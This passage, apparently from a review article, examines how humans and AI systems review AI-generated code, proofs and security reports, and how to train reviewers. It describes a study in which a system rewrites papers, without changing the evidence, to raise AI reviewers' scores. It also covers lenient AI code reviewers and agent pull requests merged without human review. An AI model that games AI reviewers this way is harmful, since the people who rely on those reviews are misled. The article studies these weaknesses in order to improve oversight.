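Singh and colleagues come closest to the full design, since they varied the label, the complexity and the correctness together. But a label changes only what the reviewer believes, and can't reproduce the faults that a model tends to introduce, such as a missing security rule in code that reads well. Complexity is also a property of the program's logic, so a complex program can still be neatly written.

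### AI reviewers of code

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can run the code it reviews. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the whole project and write their own tests, but they had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

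| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, low effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. For Opus, these figures give a d′ of about 1.1 at low effort and 1.7 at high effort, with criteria of about 1.0 and 0.7 respectively. With more effort, Opus was better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, but it was still lenient, like the AI graders of proofs. This may be partly due to the instructions, which were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

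A lenient reviewer can still be useful. If one patch in six is wrong, which is about the rate among Django patches that pass the benchmark, keeping only the patches that Opus accepts at high effort would raise the share that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%.

Opus also divided its attention unevenly, much as human reviewers do. At low effort, it skipped its reasoning step on 18 patches and accepted all of them. Six of the 18 were wrong, compared with 49 of the 72 it reasoned about. Something about the patches therefore helped it decide when to reason, but Shen and colleagues did not identify what. The simplest explanation is that easy patches needed less thought and were more often correct.

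Familiarity may have been a less reliable cue. In some reviews, Opus appeared to rely on its memory of the official fix, which it had probably seen in training. It accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) in those reviews and 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. Resemblance to a well-known fix might make a wrong patch easier to accept, though the patches in the first group may also have been harder to judge. A Claude model decided which reviews relied on memory, and nobody checked its decisions.

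The labels are the main weakness of the study. An AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be reasonable acceptances. Without those 32 patches, the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically significant for any of the models. The sample is also deliberately difficult, because every patch had already passed one set of tests. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review to decide which code to let through, but the results do little to support that approach.

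*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows more clearly what AI reviewers miss, though each experiment used only five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude caught every textbook bug in every run, including an off-by-one error and a mistake in the leap-year rule. Its detection rate varied from 0% to 100% across bugs that required knowledge of the program's field to spot. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, but in all five runs Claude raised a concern about sorting and declared the function otherwise correct. Four models from three families showed the same wide range.

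A reviewer can see a textbook bug in the code, but the code may not show the correct way to interpolate a rate. Similarly, the coding agents discussed earlier did worst when security depended on an unstated policy. A second model may therefore miss the same gap as the model that wrote the code. A written specification with test cases aimed at the defect did catch the bugs, but whoever wrote those cases already knew what to look for.

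### AI reviewers of papers

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, changed the presentation of papers while keeping the evidence fixed. They built a system that rewrites a paper to get better reviews from an AI reviewer. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, and rephrase the methods and analysis, but it could not change the data, figures, equations, proofs or results. After each revision, it used new reviews to plan further changes, for up to eight rounds, and kept only the versions that did better.

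The average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10 across more than 500 recent preprints, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Tidying sentences, reformatting tables and adding algorithm boxes helped little, and much less than repositioning the paper against earlier research or expanding the discussion. Highlighting a paper's strengths reliably helped, but trying to argue away its weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers also sometimes treated a limitation as solved when the paper had only discussed it.

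These reviewers were therefore fairly resistant to neat formatting but were swayed by a better story. Some of that influence is legitimate, since a clear account of what is new can help any reviewer see a paper's value. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the papers were right, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the reviewer missed an error. They also did not show the same pairs of papers to human referees, who might have been just as easy to impress.

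The evidence on whether author labels sway AI judges is mixed. The three AI judges that Nahar and colleagues tested on the news comments gave much the same ratings whatever the label said. But in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), where people and AI systems chose between passages in various literary styles, the AI judges' bias towards passages labelled as human-written was about 2.5 times as large as people's. Labels may influence these choices more because literary style has no correct answer.

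AI reviewers can also do better than people at some parts of reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

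The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The format may have helped them. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so they had more reason to leave out minor points. They also presented each criticism as a claim followed by quotations and comments, which looks more thorough than ordinary prose and may have influenced the raters.

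About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised an issue that no human reviewer had mentioned. But 21.0% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to add less than a second human reviewer, and agreement between two AI reviewers is weaker evidence that a paper is sound than agreement between two human reviewers.

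Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. The AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor problems. The scientists rated only the criticisms that someone had made, so the study can't show how many faults both kinds of reviewer missed.

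## What developers report and what project records show

In an experiment, reviewers look at a few files that someone else has chosen. To learn what happens in ordinary projects, researchers have surveyed developers, collected what they write online and counted the outcomes of pull requests on GitHub. Most developers say they are stricter with AI-authored code than with a colleague's, but project records support this on some measures and contradict it on others.

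### Less trust and different grounds for approval

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, using matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mostly by AI. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. When rating their initial trust in the code, 64.9% rated AI-authored pull requests lower than human ones, 24.3% rated them the same and 10.9% rated them higher.

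| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| The size of the change affects my trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| I approve mainly because I can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If part of the change stays uncertain, I block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
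| Unclear ownership makes me stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The author's track record seems to count for less when an AI wrote the code, but the survey can't show this directly because it listed different options for human and AI work. For human work, 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record influenced their trust. For AI work, the options instead included the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, which 57.5% chose, and the reputation of the AI tool, which 32.3% chose. Similarly, 72.5% chose the author's familiarity with the relevant part of the program for human work, while 44.1% chose the prompter's familiarity for AI work.

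Respondents brought up polish when they explained in their own words what makes AI-authored pull requests harder to approve, although neat code was not on the list of cues. Of the 158 who found them harder, 29.1% described code that looks right but is wrong. More of them (40.5%) raised a problem of substance, the AI's lack of knowledge of the project.

The share of reviewers who rely on their own reasoning nearly doubles for AI-authored code, but other answers don't show that they think harder about it. Fewer respondents said they work through difficult logic in their heads when an AI wrote it (46.2%, compared with 56.4% for human code), and this activity kept the same average rank when they ordered their review activities by time. Each respondent could name only one main ground for approval, so more may have chosen personal reasoning mostly because they trusted the alternatives less. Respondents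 run or inspect tests more often for AI code (65.0% against 52.1%), yet fewer of them treat the tests as enough.

Respondents saw the human version of each question first, with the AI version on the same page, and knew the survey compared the two. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the contrast. Even so, about half gave the same reason for approval in both cases.

### When the automated tests pass

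The same people also rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the project's automated tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored | Respondents who rated the AI version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% |
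| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% |
| Concurrent code | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% |

The drop is largest for refactoring, which reorganises code and should leave its behaviour unchanged. Tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover, so the reviewer has to check the rest or take it on trust. Respondents seem more willing to trust a colleague. For security-sensitive code, hardly anyone would accept either version without an explanation, so there was little room for a drop.

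The human version again came first, and the AI version put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. A question that mentions explanations may well make people want one, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

They also asked what makes an AI-authored pull request from a newcomer credible. Of the respondents, 82.4% rated a professional response to the first round of feedback as highly influential, and 81.2% said the same of evidence of testing, but only 23.4% did for an active GitHub profile. The most common reason to put off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). These preferences fit the earlier argument about signals that take effort to produce, since answering a reviewer's questions usually requires some understanding of the change. But coding agents can also draft those answers, so this cue may weaken.

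### A theory of polish and scepticism

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University tried to explain how attitudes like these affect review. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and had a language model label the arguments in a sample of 3,100. They then built a theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

According to the theory, reviewers read polished code less closely, so they catch fewer faults. They also finish sooner, but only because they pay less attention. Sceptical reviewers read more closely, so they catch more faults but take longer. Scepticism can therefore offset the effect of polish, but polish also makes reviewers less sceptical, because clean code looks safe. Reviewers stay sceptical because they see the output change from one run to the next. If that is right, more consistent models will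 make reviewers less wary, whether or not the remaining faults are easier to see.

A reviewer with too many pull requests may skim all of them, including those she distrusts, and long spells of reviewing can make her less willing to do it well. Shallow reading then leaves her with a poorer understanding of the program, which makes the next review harder. Under the theory, developers can therefore sincerely report more scepticism while their reviews become less thorough.

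The team did not test these hypotheses about cause and effect. The documents show what practitioners argue, and some come from companies that sell review tools. The team also warns that language models may have written some of the documents in whole or in part. A model-written post saying that polish makes reviewers less careful is not evidence that any reviewer has had that experience. The thousands of documents are also not independent observations, because people who write about a popular topic repeat one another.

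The survey gives some evidence that developers are sceptical, but it did not measure how closely they read. In one of the experiments described earlier, an AI label led practitioners to look longer at code, and in another it had no clear effect on decisions.

### Are reviewers checking more or less?

The Carnegie Mellon team turned to theory because its GitHub data was hard to interpret. The team had traced pull requests in 2,860 public projects that use both human and agent contributions. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share was roughly 12%, close to the share for human pull requests, which had held steady at about 14%. Over the same period, the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. By these measures, projects often merged agents' code without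 review at first and then became more careful.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of the opposite. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months in 2025, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths of the reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median time between a pull request opening and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because pull requests waited longer in the queue.

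Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had grown used to approving, because they not only approved more often but also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have inspected the code as thoroughly as before. But the fall in comments is weak evidence of less careful reading, because better code leaves less to comment on and reviews that end in approval usually contain fewer comments than those that ask for changes.

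Better code alone could raise approval rates about as much as in the study. Suppose a reviewer always approves 60% of sound pull requests and 10% of faulty ones. If the share of sound pull requests rises from 40% to 54%, her approval rate rises from 30% to 37%. Yu and colleagues did not measure how good the agents' code was, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the period. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% between January and June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, but one would still expect approval of the agents' pull requests to rise if the agents were improving.

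The two results could both be true, although the Carnegie Mellon team presents them as opposites. One is about whether anyone reviewed a merged pull request, and the other is about what regular reviewers decided. A project that starts reviewing every agent pull request without adding reviewers might well get more reviews with less attention in each. The results also cover periods that barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when the fall in unreviewed merges had just begun.

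### Who counts as a reviewer

Even within one dataset, the conclusion can depend on a definition. The Carnegie Mellon team sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review. The table shows the average project's figures over the whole period.

| People who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
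| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests receive independent review more often than human ones depends on who counts as the author. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it has reviewed someone else's work if the agent is the author, but her own work if the agent is only a tool. If the agent counts as the author, 65.5% of agent pull requests received an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. The share for agents drops to 25.4% if the developer counts as the author.

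The choice of reviewer also matters for cues. The developer who gave the instructions knows what the code is supposed to do, while a stranger has to work it out. But the developer also wants the change merged, and may be too ready to accept code that looks finished.

The share of pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on how it is averaged. The first row of the table shows 34.5% of agent pull requests with no review, nearly three times the 12% for February 2026. The higher figure weights every project equally and includes the early months, while the lower one pools all pull requests from a single month, so large projects dominate it. In the median project, almost all merged pull requests were reviewed in every month, whoever wrote them. A minority of projects accounts for most of the unreviewed code.

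All these figures also depend on recognising agents by account names, branch names and similar traces, so code that a developer generated with AI and submitted under her own name counts as human-written.

### Security reports at curl

Maintainers of the data-transfer program curl have published an unusually long account of how polished machine-written work affected their project. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security holes. By July 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), the scheme had uncovered 81 real ones and paid over $90,000.

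By then, however, about 20% of the year's reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to describe a genuine vulnerability. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg describes false reports that looked serious because they were long and elaborate, but named functions that don't exist. Others flagged `strcpy`, a common text-copying function that can be dangerous but often isn't, so these reports themselves relied on a surface cue.

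Three or four members of a seven-person team worked on each report, and each spent half an hour to three hours on it. With 5% of reports identifying a real vulnerability, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each one. About three-quarters of the reports were neither obvious slop nor genuine vulnerabilities, so AI was not the only cause. Stenberg suspected that AI had helped write many of these reports too, but he couldn't tell.

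According to the Linux news site LWN, the team added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Banning reporters did little good because they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only somewhat. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Even then, Stenberg did not regard AI use as a sign of a bad report. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

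In *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg writes that slop stopped being a problem in March 2026, although he could tell from the wording that almost every report now involved AI. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, he described receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. The reports were still long and detailed, but their quality was "way higher than ever before".

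A report in a chatbot's style was therefore probably worthless in mid-2025 but worth reading by the following spring. A maintainer who had learned from the 2025 reports to discard anything in that style would have missed real vulnerabilities in the later ones. We can't tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from ending the rewards, which had attracted people hoping for easy money. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub and back during that time.

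Good reports still need checking. On daniel.haxx.se (2026), Stenberg sorts 45 AI findings into five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs and one that was backwards. Following the backwards one would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considers the findings high quality overall but thinks bugs were too readily labelled vulnerabilities, so the label was a poorer guide than the technical description beneath it.

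### Where answers and records part

What developers say and what projects do differ most clearly on refactoring. In the survey, 19.7% of developers said they were likely to accept an AI-authored refactoring without further explanation, even if it had passed its tests. Among the projects in the Carnegie Mellon data that merge some pull requests without review, 41% of agents' refactorings were merged with no human review. For new tests, the figures are closer, at 61.5% and 69%. Human pull requests in those projects went unreviewed between 8% and 14% of the time, depending on their type, so the recorded reviews suggest these projects were less strict with agents. Some developers may have read the agent's code on their own machines before submitting it, which GitHub doesn't record.

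Projects rejected agent-assisted code less often than the survey's figures on trust might suggest. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. Projects accepted 83.8% of the pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of the others. Of those accepted, they merged 54.9% of the Claude Code requests and 58.5% of the others without revision. They usually rejected the agent's work for reasons such as its size or a better alternative, and seldom for a flaw peculiar to AI code.

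The seven-point gap in acceptance rates seems small, given that nearly two-thirds of reviewers say they trust AI-authored code less. The same developers submitted both groups of changes, and respondents said the prompter's expertise matters to them, so reviewers may extend their trust in a colleague to whatever she submits. They may also have examined the agents' code more strictly and found most of it acceptable. Acceptance rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show how many accepted changes were faulty.

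People also describe their own habits imperfectly. In the eye-tracking study mentioned earlier, every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% said they did. Survey respondents describe a typical review that they have time to think about, while project records also include reviews done when developers are tired or rushed. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the people surveyed and those in the records, since developers who volunteer for a survey on reviewing AI code probably care about it more than most.

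Comparing each person's survey answers with that person's reviews would settle this last point. Rahman and colleagues invited 516 developers from AIDev, the collection of agent pull requests that Yu and colleagues analysed, so some people may appear in both studies. But the survey was anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to the reviews.

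## Whether reviewers can be retrained

Most developers already say they trust AI-authored code less than a colleague's, but reviewers also need to know where to look for faults. To learn this, they need practice on faults that machines make. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition imply that this practice will work only if reviewers see enough real examples and quickly find out whether they were right. The faults must also stay similar long enough for the lessons to be useful.

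Retraining can aim to have reviewers drop cues that no longer work, learn new ones, or replace cues with direct checks. To stop treating neatness as a sign of correctness, a reviewer has to see enough neat work that is wrong and untidy work that is right. To learn a new cue, she has to find out which features accompany faults in a model's work, such as a thin argument at the hard step of a proof. Direct checks include looking up what a cited lemma says. Reference checkers and proof assistants automate some of these checks, but a reviewer still needs a way to decide which of the rest to spend time on.

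No published trial appears to have trained experienced reviewers on errors in machine-generated work and then measured their misses and false alarms. The nearest evidence comes from classrooms and from experiments in which people search images.

### Courses that use machine mistakes

The largest classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues, 2026), planted bugs in AI-written code. In an introductory C course at the University of Auckland, 917 students wrote prompts and GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs. If a program passed hidden tests, the system asked the same model for five versions with a realistic bug and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. One bug made a counter go up by two instead of one. Students could edit the code or send another prompt, but since the system broke nearly every correct program, they could rarely finish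 by prompting alone.

Pădurean and colleagues found that when the first program contained a planted bug, 68% of students edited the code themselves, and 90% solved the problem with their next step, whether an edit or a prompt. When the model had made the mistake unaided, the figures were 45% and 51%. The median repair changed four characters for planted bugs and 24 for the model's own mistakes. They don't conclude that planted bugs are easier in general, because the system planted them only where the model had already solved the problem. The study had no group that worked without planted bugs, so it can't show whether the students became better reviewers.

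The exercise covers only part of a reviewer's job. Students knew from the tests that the program was wrong, so they had to find the fault but never had to decide whether there was one. About 93% of the programs were faulty, so a student who assumed that every program was wrong would nearly always have been right. The same assumption would cause many false alarms in a job where most code is sound.

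A PhD course in machine learning came closer to real reviewing. According to *The Ghost in the Theorem*, a blog post by the instructor, the homework included unedited proofs from several leading models. Students had to say which proofs were correct and find the exact point where the reasoning failed in the others. In some of the faulty proofs, an equation or symbol appeared without explanation. The instructor was pleased with the results, but the post reports no scores or comparison group.

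*Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses* (Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas, 2025) surveyed 17 students from three undergraduate courses that allowed Microsoft's Copilot. One student said that the AI made mistakes a human wouldn't, that these were "very obvious to spot", and that the work was "more like debugging code than writing a proof". But students can only describe the mistakes they noticed, and the study did not measure learning.

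Students need practice checking human proofs too. *Scaffold Write Debug* (2026), a paper on teaching real analysis, cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which students tended to focus on a proof's appearance instead of whether it proved the statement. It also cites evidence that regular practice in checking proofs can help students improve their own. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes assignments in which students find and repair the first serious error in a short proof, or mark the unsupported steps in an AI's proof and replace them with valid arguments. These assignments teach students to check the reasoning directly, which they could also do with proofs written by people.

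### Does training only make people suspicious?

Experiments on AI-generated faces measure both misses and false alarms. Participants have to tell the generated faces from photographs of real people. This task is very different from reviewing a proof, but the experiments show how a short lesson can affect people's judgment.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 184 people into two groups. Halfway through a test of 32 images, one group had a lesson on signs of a generated face, such as mismatched earrings and unnaturally smooth skin, while the other had a coffee break. The table shows how they did on the remaining 16 images, half of which were generated. The last two rows are calculated from the group averages.

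| | Lesson | Coffee break |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces caught | 79.1% | 58.3% |
| Real faces wrongly flagged | 36.8% | 21.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.24 | 0.29 |

The trained group caught more generated faces largely because they used a looser criterion for calling a face generated, so they flagged more real faces too. The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. If only one face in twenty were generated and each group flagged real and generated faces at the same rates as before, the trained group would be right 64% of the time and the untrained group 77%. Similar training could make code reviewers less accurate if most of the code they see is sound.

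Other training has improved sensitivity. Gray, Davis and colleagues (*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, 2025) gave people a five-minute lesson that included ten practice faces with feedback. Among people of ordinary ability, average sensitivity (d′) was −0.49 without the lesson and −0.07 with it. The untrained group did worse than chance because they found generated faces more convincing than real ones, and the trained group only reached chance. Among "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good with faces, d′ was 0.02 without the lesson and 0.74 with it. The lesson may not explain the whole difference, because the trained groups took longer over each face and were recruited separately from the untrained groups.

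Training does not have to increase false alarms either. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a brief course helped analysts tell generated images from photographs and reduced the number of photographs they wrongly flagged. The course taught them to allow for uncertainty as well as to look for recurring flaws. The studies differ too much to show what prevented the extra false alarms, but a course for reviewers should at least include plenty of sound work and feedback when they wrongly flag it.

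### Planted errors in airport screening

Airport security officers rarely see a real bomb or gun in a bag. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of dangerous items to some of the bag images officers inspect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require the system and that it also identifies officers who miss too many threats. An officer who spots a projected item learns at once that it was a test.

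*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found detection rates rose in airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not. Performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works. Becker and colleagues therefore tested the idea in a laboratory with students who searched for letters.

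In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. When the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Their false-alarm rate did not change reliably and stayed below 2.2%. The extra displays worked equally well whether students saw them in one block or scattered through the task.

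The benefit depended on what the experimenters planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. If every planted letter was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often.

A fourth experiment compared planted letters with and without feedback, using one letter for 80% of the planted displays and the other for 20%. Students found the frequently planted letter 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%, and they improved even without feedback. Becker and colleagues think planting a letter works mainly by making it seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because students who received it did better overall and it seemed to help with the rarely planted letter.

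If code review works the same way, a team that plants only missing null checks will train its reviewers to find only those, so the planted faults should be as varied as the real ones. Training for variety may be easier with code than with letters, because a reviewer can learn a general question, such as who is allowed to call a function, and apply it to code that looks nothing like the example. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of weapons would help people find weapons in general.

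Planted faults also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that projected images sometimes contain visible artefacts, which could make the system less effective. A reviewer might similarly learn to notice the one altered line in an otherwise consistent function, which would help her find planted faults but not the model's own.

### Recognising the author and recognising the fault

People who often use chatbots can become good at recognising machine-written text, but a reviewer who recognises it still doesn't know whether it is right.

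The earlier example had 100 human submissions and 100 machine submissions, with 20 faulty ones in each batch. Suppose a reviewer recognises every machine submission, rejects them all, and accepts every human one. She rejects 20 of the 40 faulty submissions and 80 of the 160 sound ones. Both rates are 50%, so her d′ for faults is zero, even though she always tells machine submissions from human ones.

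Knowing whether a machine wrote a submission helps if machines make more mistakes than people. If 30 of the 100 machine submissions and 10 of the 100 human ones were faulty, rejecting every machine submission would catch 75% of the faulty work and reject 44% of the sound work, for a d′ of 0.83. But the reviewer still couldn't tell which of the machine submissions to read first. When most submissions come from machines, as with the curl security reports of 2026, knowing the author hardly narrows the search.

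Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the code helps a reviewer choose which checks to make. In *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, Spinellis (2026) proposes that developers record the AI tool, the model and the prompts with each change they save. He argues that this record can guide a review, because "humans and AI fail in different ways", and can help a team trace related problems when a bug appears long afterwards. A reviewer who has the record doesn't have to guess the author from the style, and can compare the code with what the developer asked for. A team could also use these records to collect examples of each model's faults to train reviewers.

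### A practice session for code reviewers

The following session is invented and is meant to avoid the weaknesses of these studies. The organiser chooses 20 changes of about 30 lines each, ten by colleagues and ten by the AI model that the team currently uses. Four changes in each group of ten contain one fault each, and the reviewer knows this rate in advance. Some faults come from the project's history, and the organiser plants the rest. They include both wrong lines and omissions, such as a missing permission check.

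Among the AI changes, the faulty ones are neat as often as the sound ones, so neatness is no help. The organiser leaves the style of the human changes alone, since the reviewer shouldn't unlearn a cue that still works on her colleagues' code. The session then goes as follows:

1. The reviewer reads the original request and the change, and may run the code. She has three minutes.
2. She accepts the change or flags a particular line or omission, and estimates the chance that the change is faulty.
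3. The organiser immediately shows her the fault and a test that exposes it, or tells her that the change is sound.
4. After the last change, the organiser counts her misses and false alarms, separately for human and AI work.

A flag in the wrong place doesn't count as finding the fault. If the reviewer finds a real bug in a supposedly sound change, the organiser corrects the answer key.

Sixteen faults are too few to score one person precisely, but they give an idea of what to look for. The table shows invented results for the AI changes over four sessions, with two possible outcomes after more practice.

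| AI changes over four sessions | Faults missed | Sound changes flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 of 16 | 6 of 24 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Later, if she has only become stricter | 4 of 16 | 16 of 24 | 0.24 | −0.55 |
| Later, if she can recognise the faults | 4 of 16 | 6 of 24 | 1.35 | 0.00 |

Reviewers' confidence ratings reveal differences between missed faults that an organiser would overlook by only counting them. If a reviewer accepts a faulty change but gives it a 45% chance of being faulty, she has noticed something and may only need more time. If she gives it 5%, she probably doesn't know that this kind of fault exists.

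Faults are much more common in the session than in ordinary work, and because of the low-prevalence effect, a reviewer may become less vigilant when she returns to her normal queue. A team could also plant an occasional fault in real reviews, much as airports plant fake threats in baggage screening. It would have to tell reviewers about the practice and make sure the system can't merge the planted code.

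### When the next model arrives

A team that spends months teaching reviewers one model's habits may find that the next release has different ones. Such cues can change quickly in generated faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 images from each of five image generators. Malformed teeth appeared in more than a fifth of the images from StyleGAN3, a 2021 system, but in none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. An overly perfect look appeared in more than half of the images from those two newer systems and in none from the three older ones.

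Guo and colleagues then trained 524 people, each of whom saw faces from only one generator. Some took a general lesson covering all five generators, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Others took a lesson on the generator whose faces they saw, with a video of one to three minutes and five questions. The table shows how often they judged single images correctly before and after the lesson.

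| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The specific lesson was shorter but produced larger gains for every generator except StyleGAN2, where the two lessons worked about equally well. The general lesson made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion images, perhaps because they looked for signs that those images rarely have. The study had no untrained group, but people who had a coffee break in Rehman and colleagues' experiment hardly improved, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

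Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. They judged faces from the same generator as before, so the result shows that they remembered the lesson but not that it would work on a newer model. None of the face-training experiments described here taught people about one generator and then tested them on its successor.

It is hard to predict whether a new model's work will be harder to judge. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study found the two newest generators' work the easiest to judge, even before they received training. But *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on how people look at such material, concludes that detection gets harder as images become more realistic and have fewer visible flaws.

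Direct checks should stay useful longer than cues as models change. A reviewer who compares a cited theorem with the published version doesn't need to know which model wrote the proof. A reviewer who asks which users may read a file can find a missing permission check in anyone's code. For cues that depend on the model, a team can add work from each new model to its practice sessions and see whether reviewers' scores drop.

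Suitable examples will be hard to find just after a release, when few people know what mistakes the new model makes. A team could ask the model to plant bugs in its own code, as the Auckland system did, but the bugs a model plants on request may differ from those it makes by accident.

### When a checklist becomes another cue

A checklist can make direct checks routine. AIRA, Parris's framework for code that hides its own failures, has 15 checks, including one for whether the tests cover failures as well as normal use. The reviewer marks each one "pass", "fail" or "unknown". Two of the checks always need human judgment, and in critical code an "unknown" counts as a failure until someone investigates it. Parris warns that passing every check doesn't mean the code is safe. He tested the checks with a scanner, so we don't know whether the list helps human reviewers find more faults.

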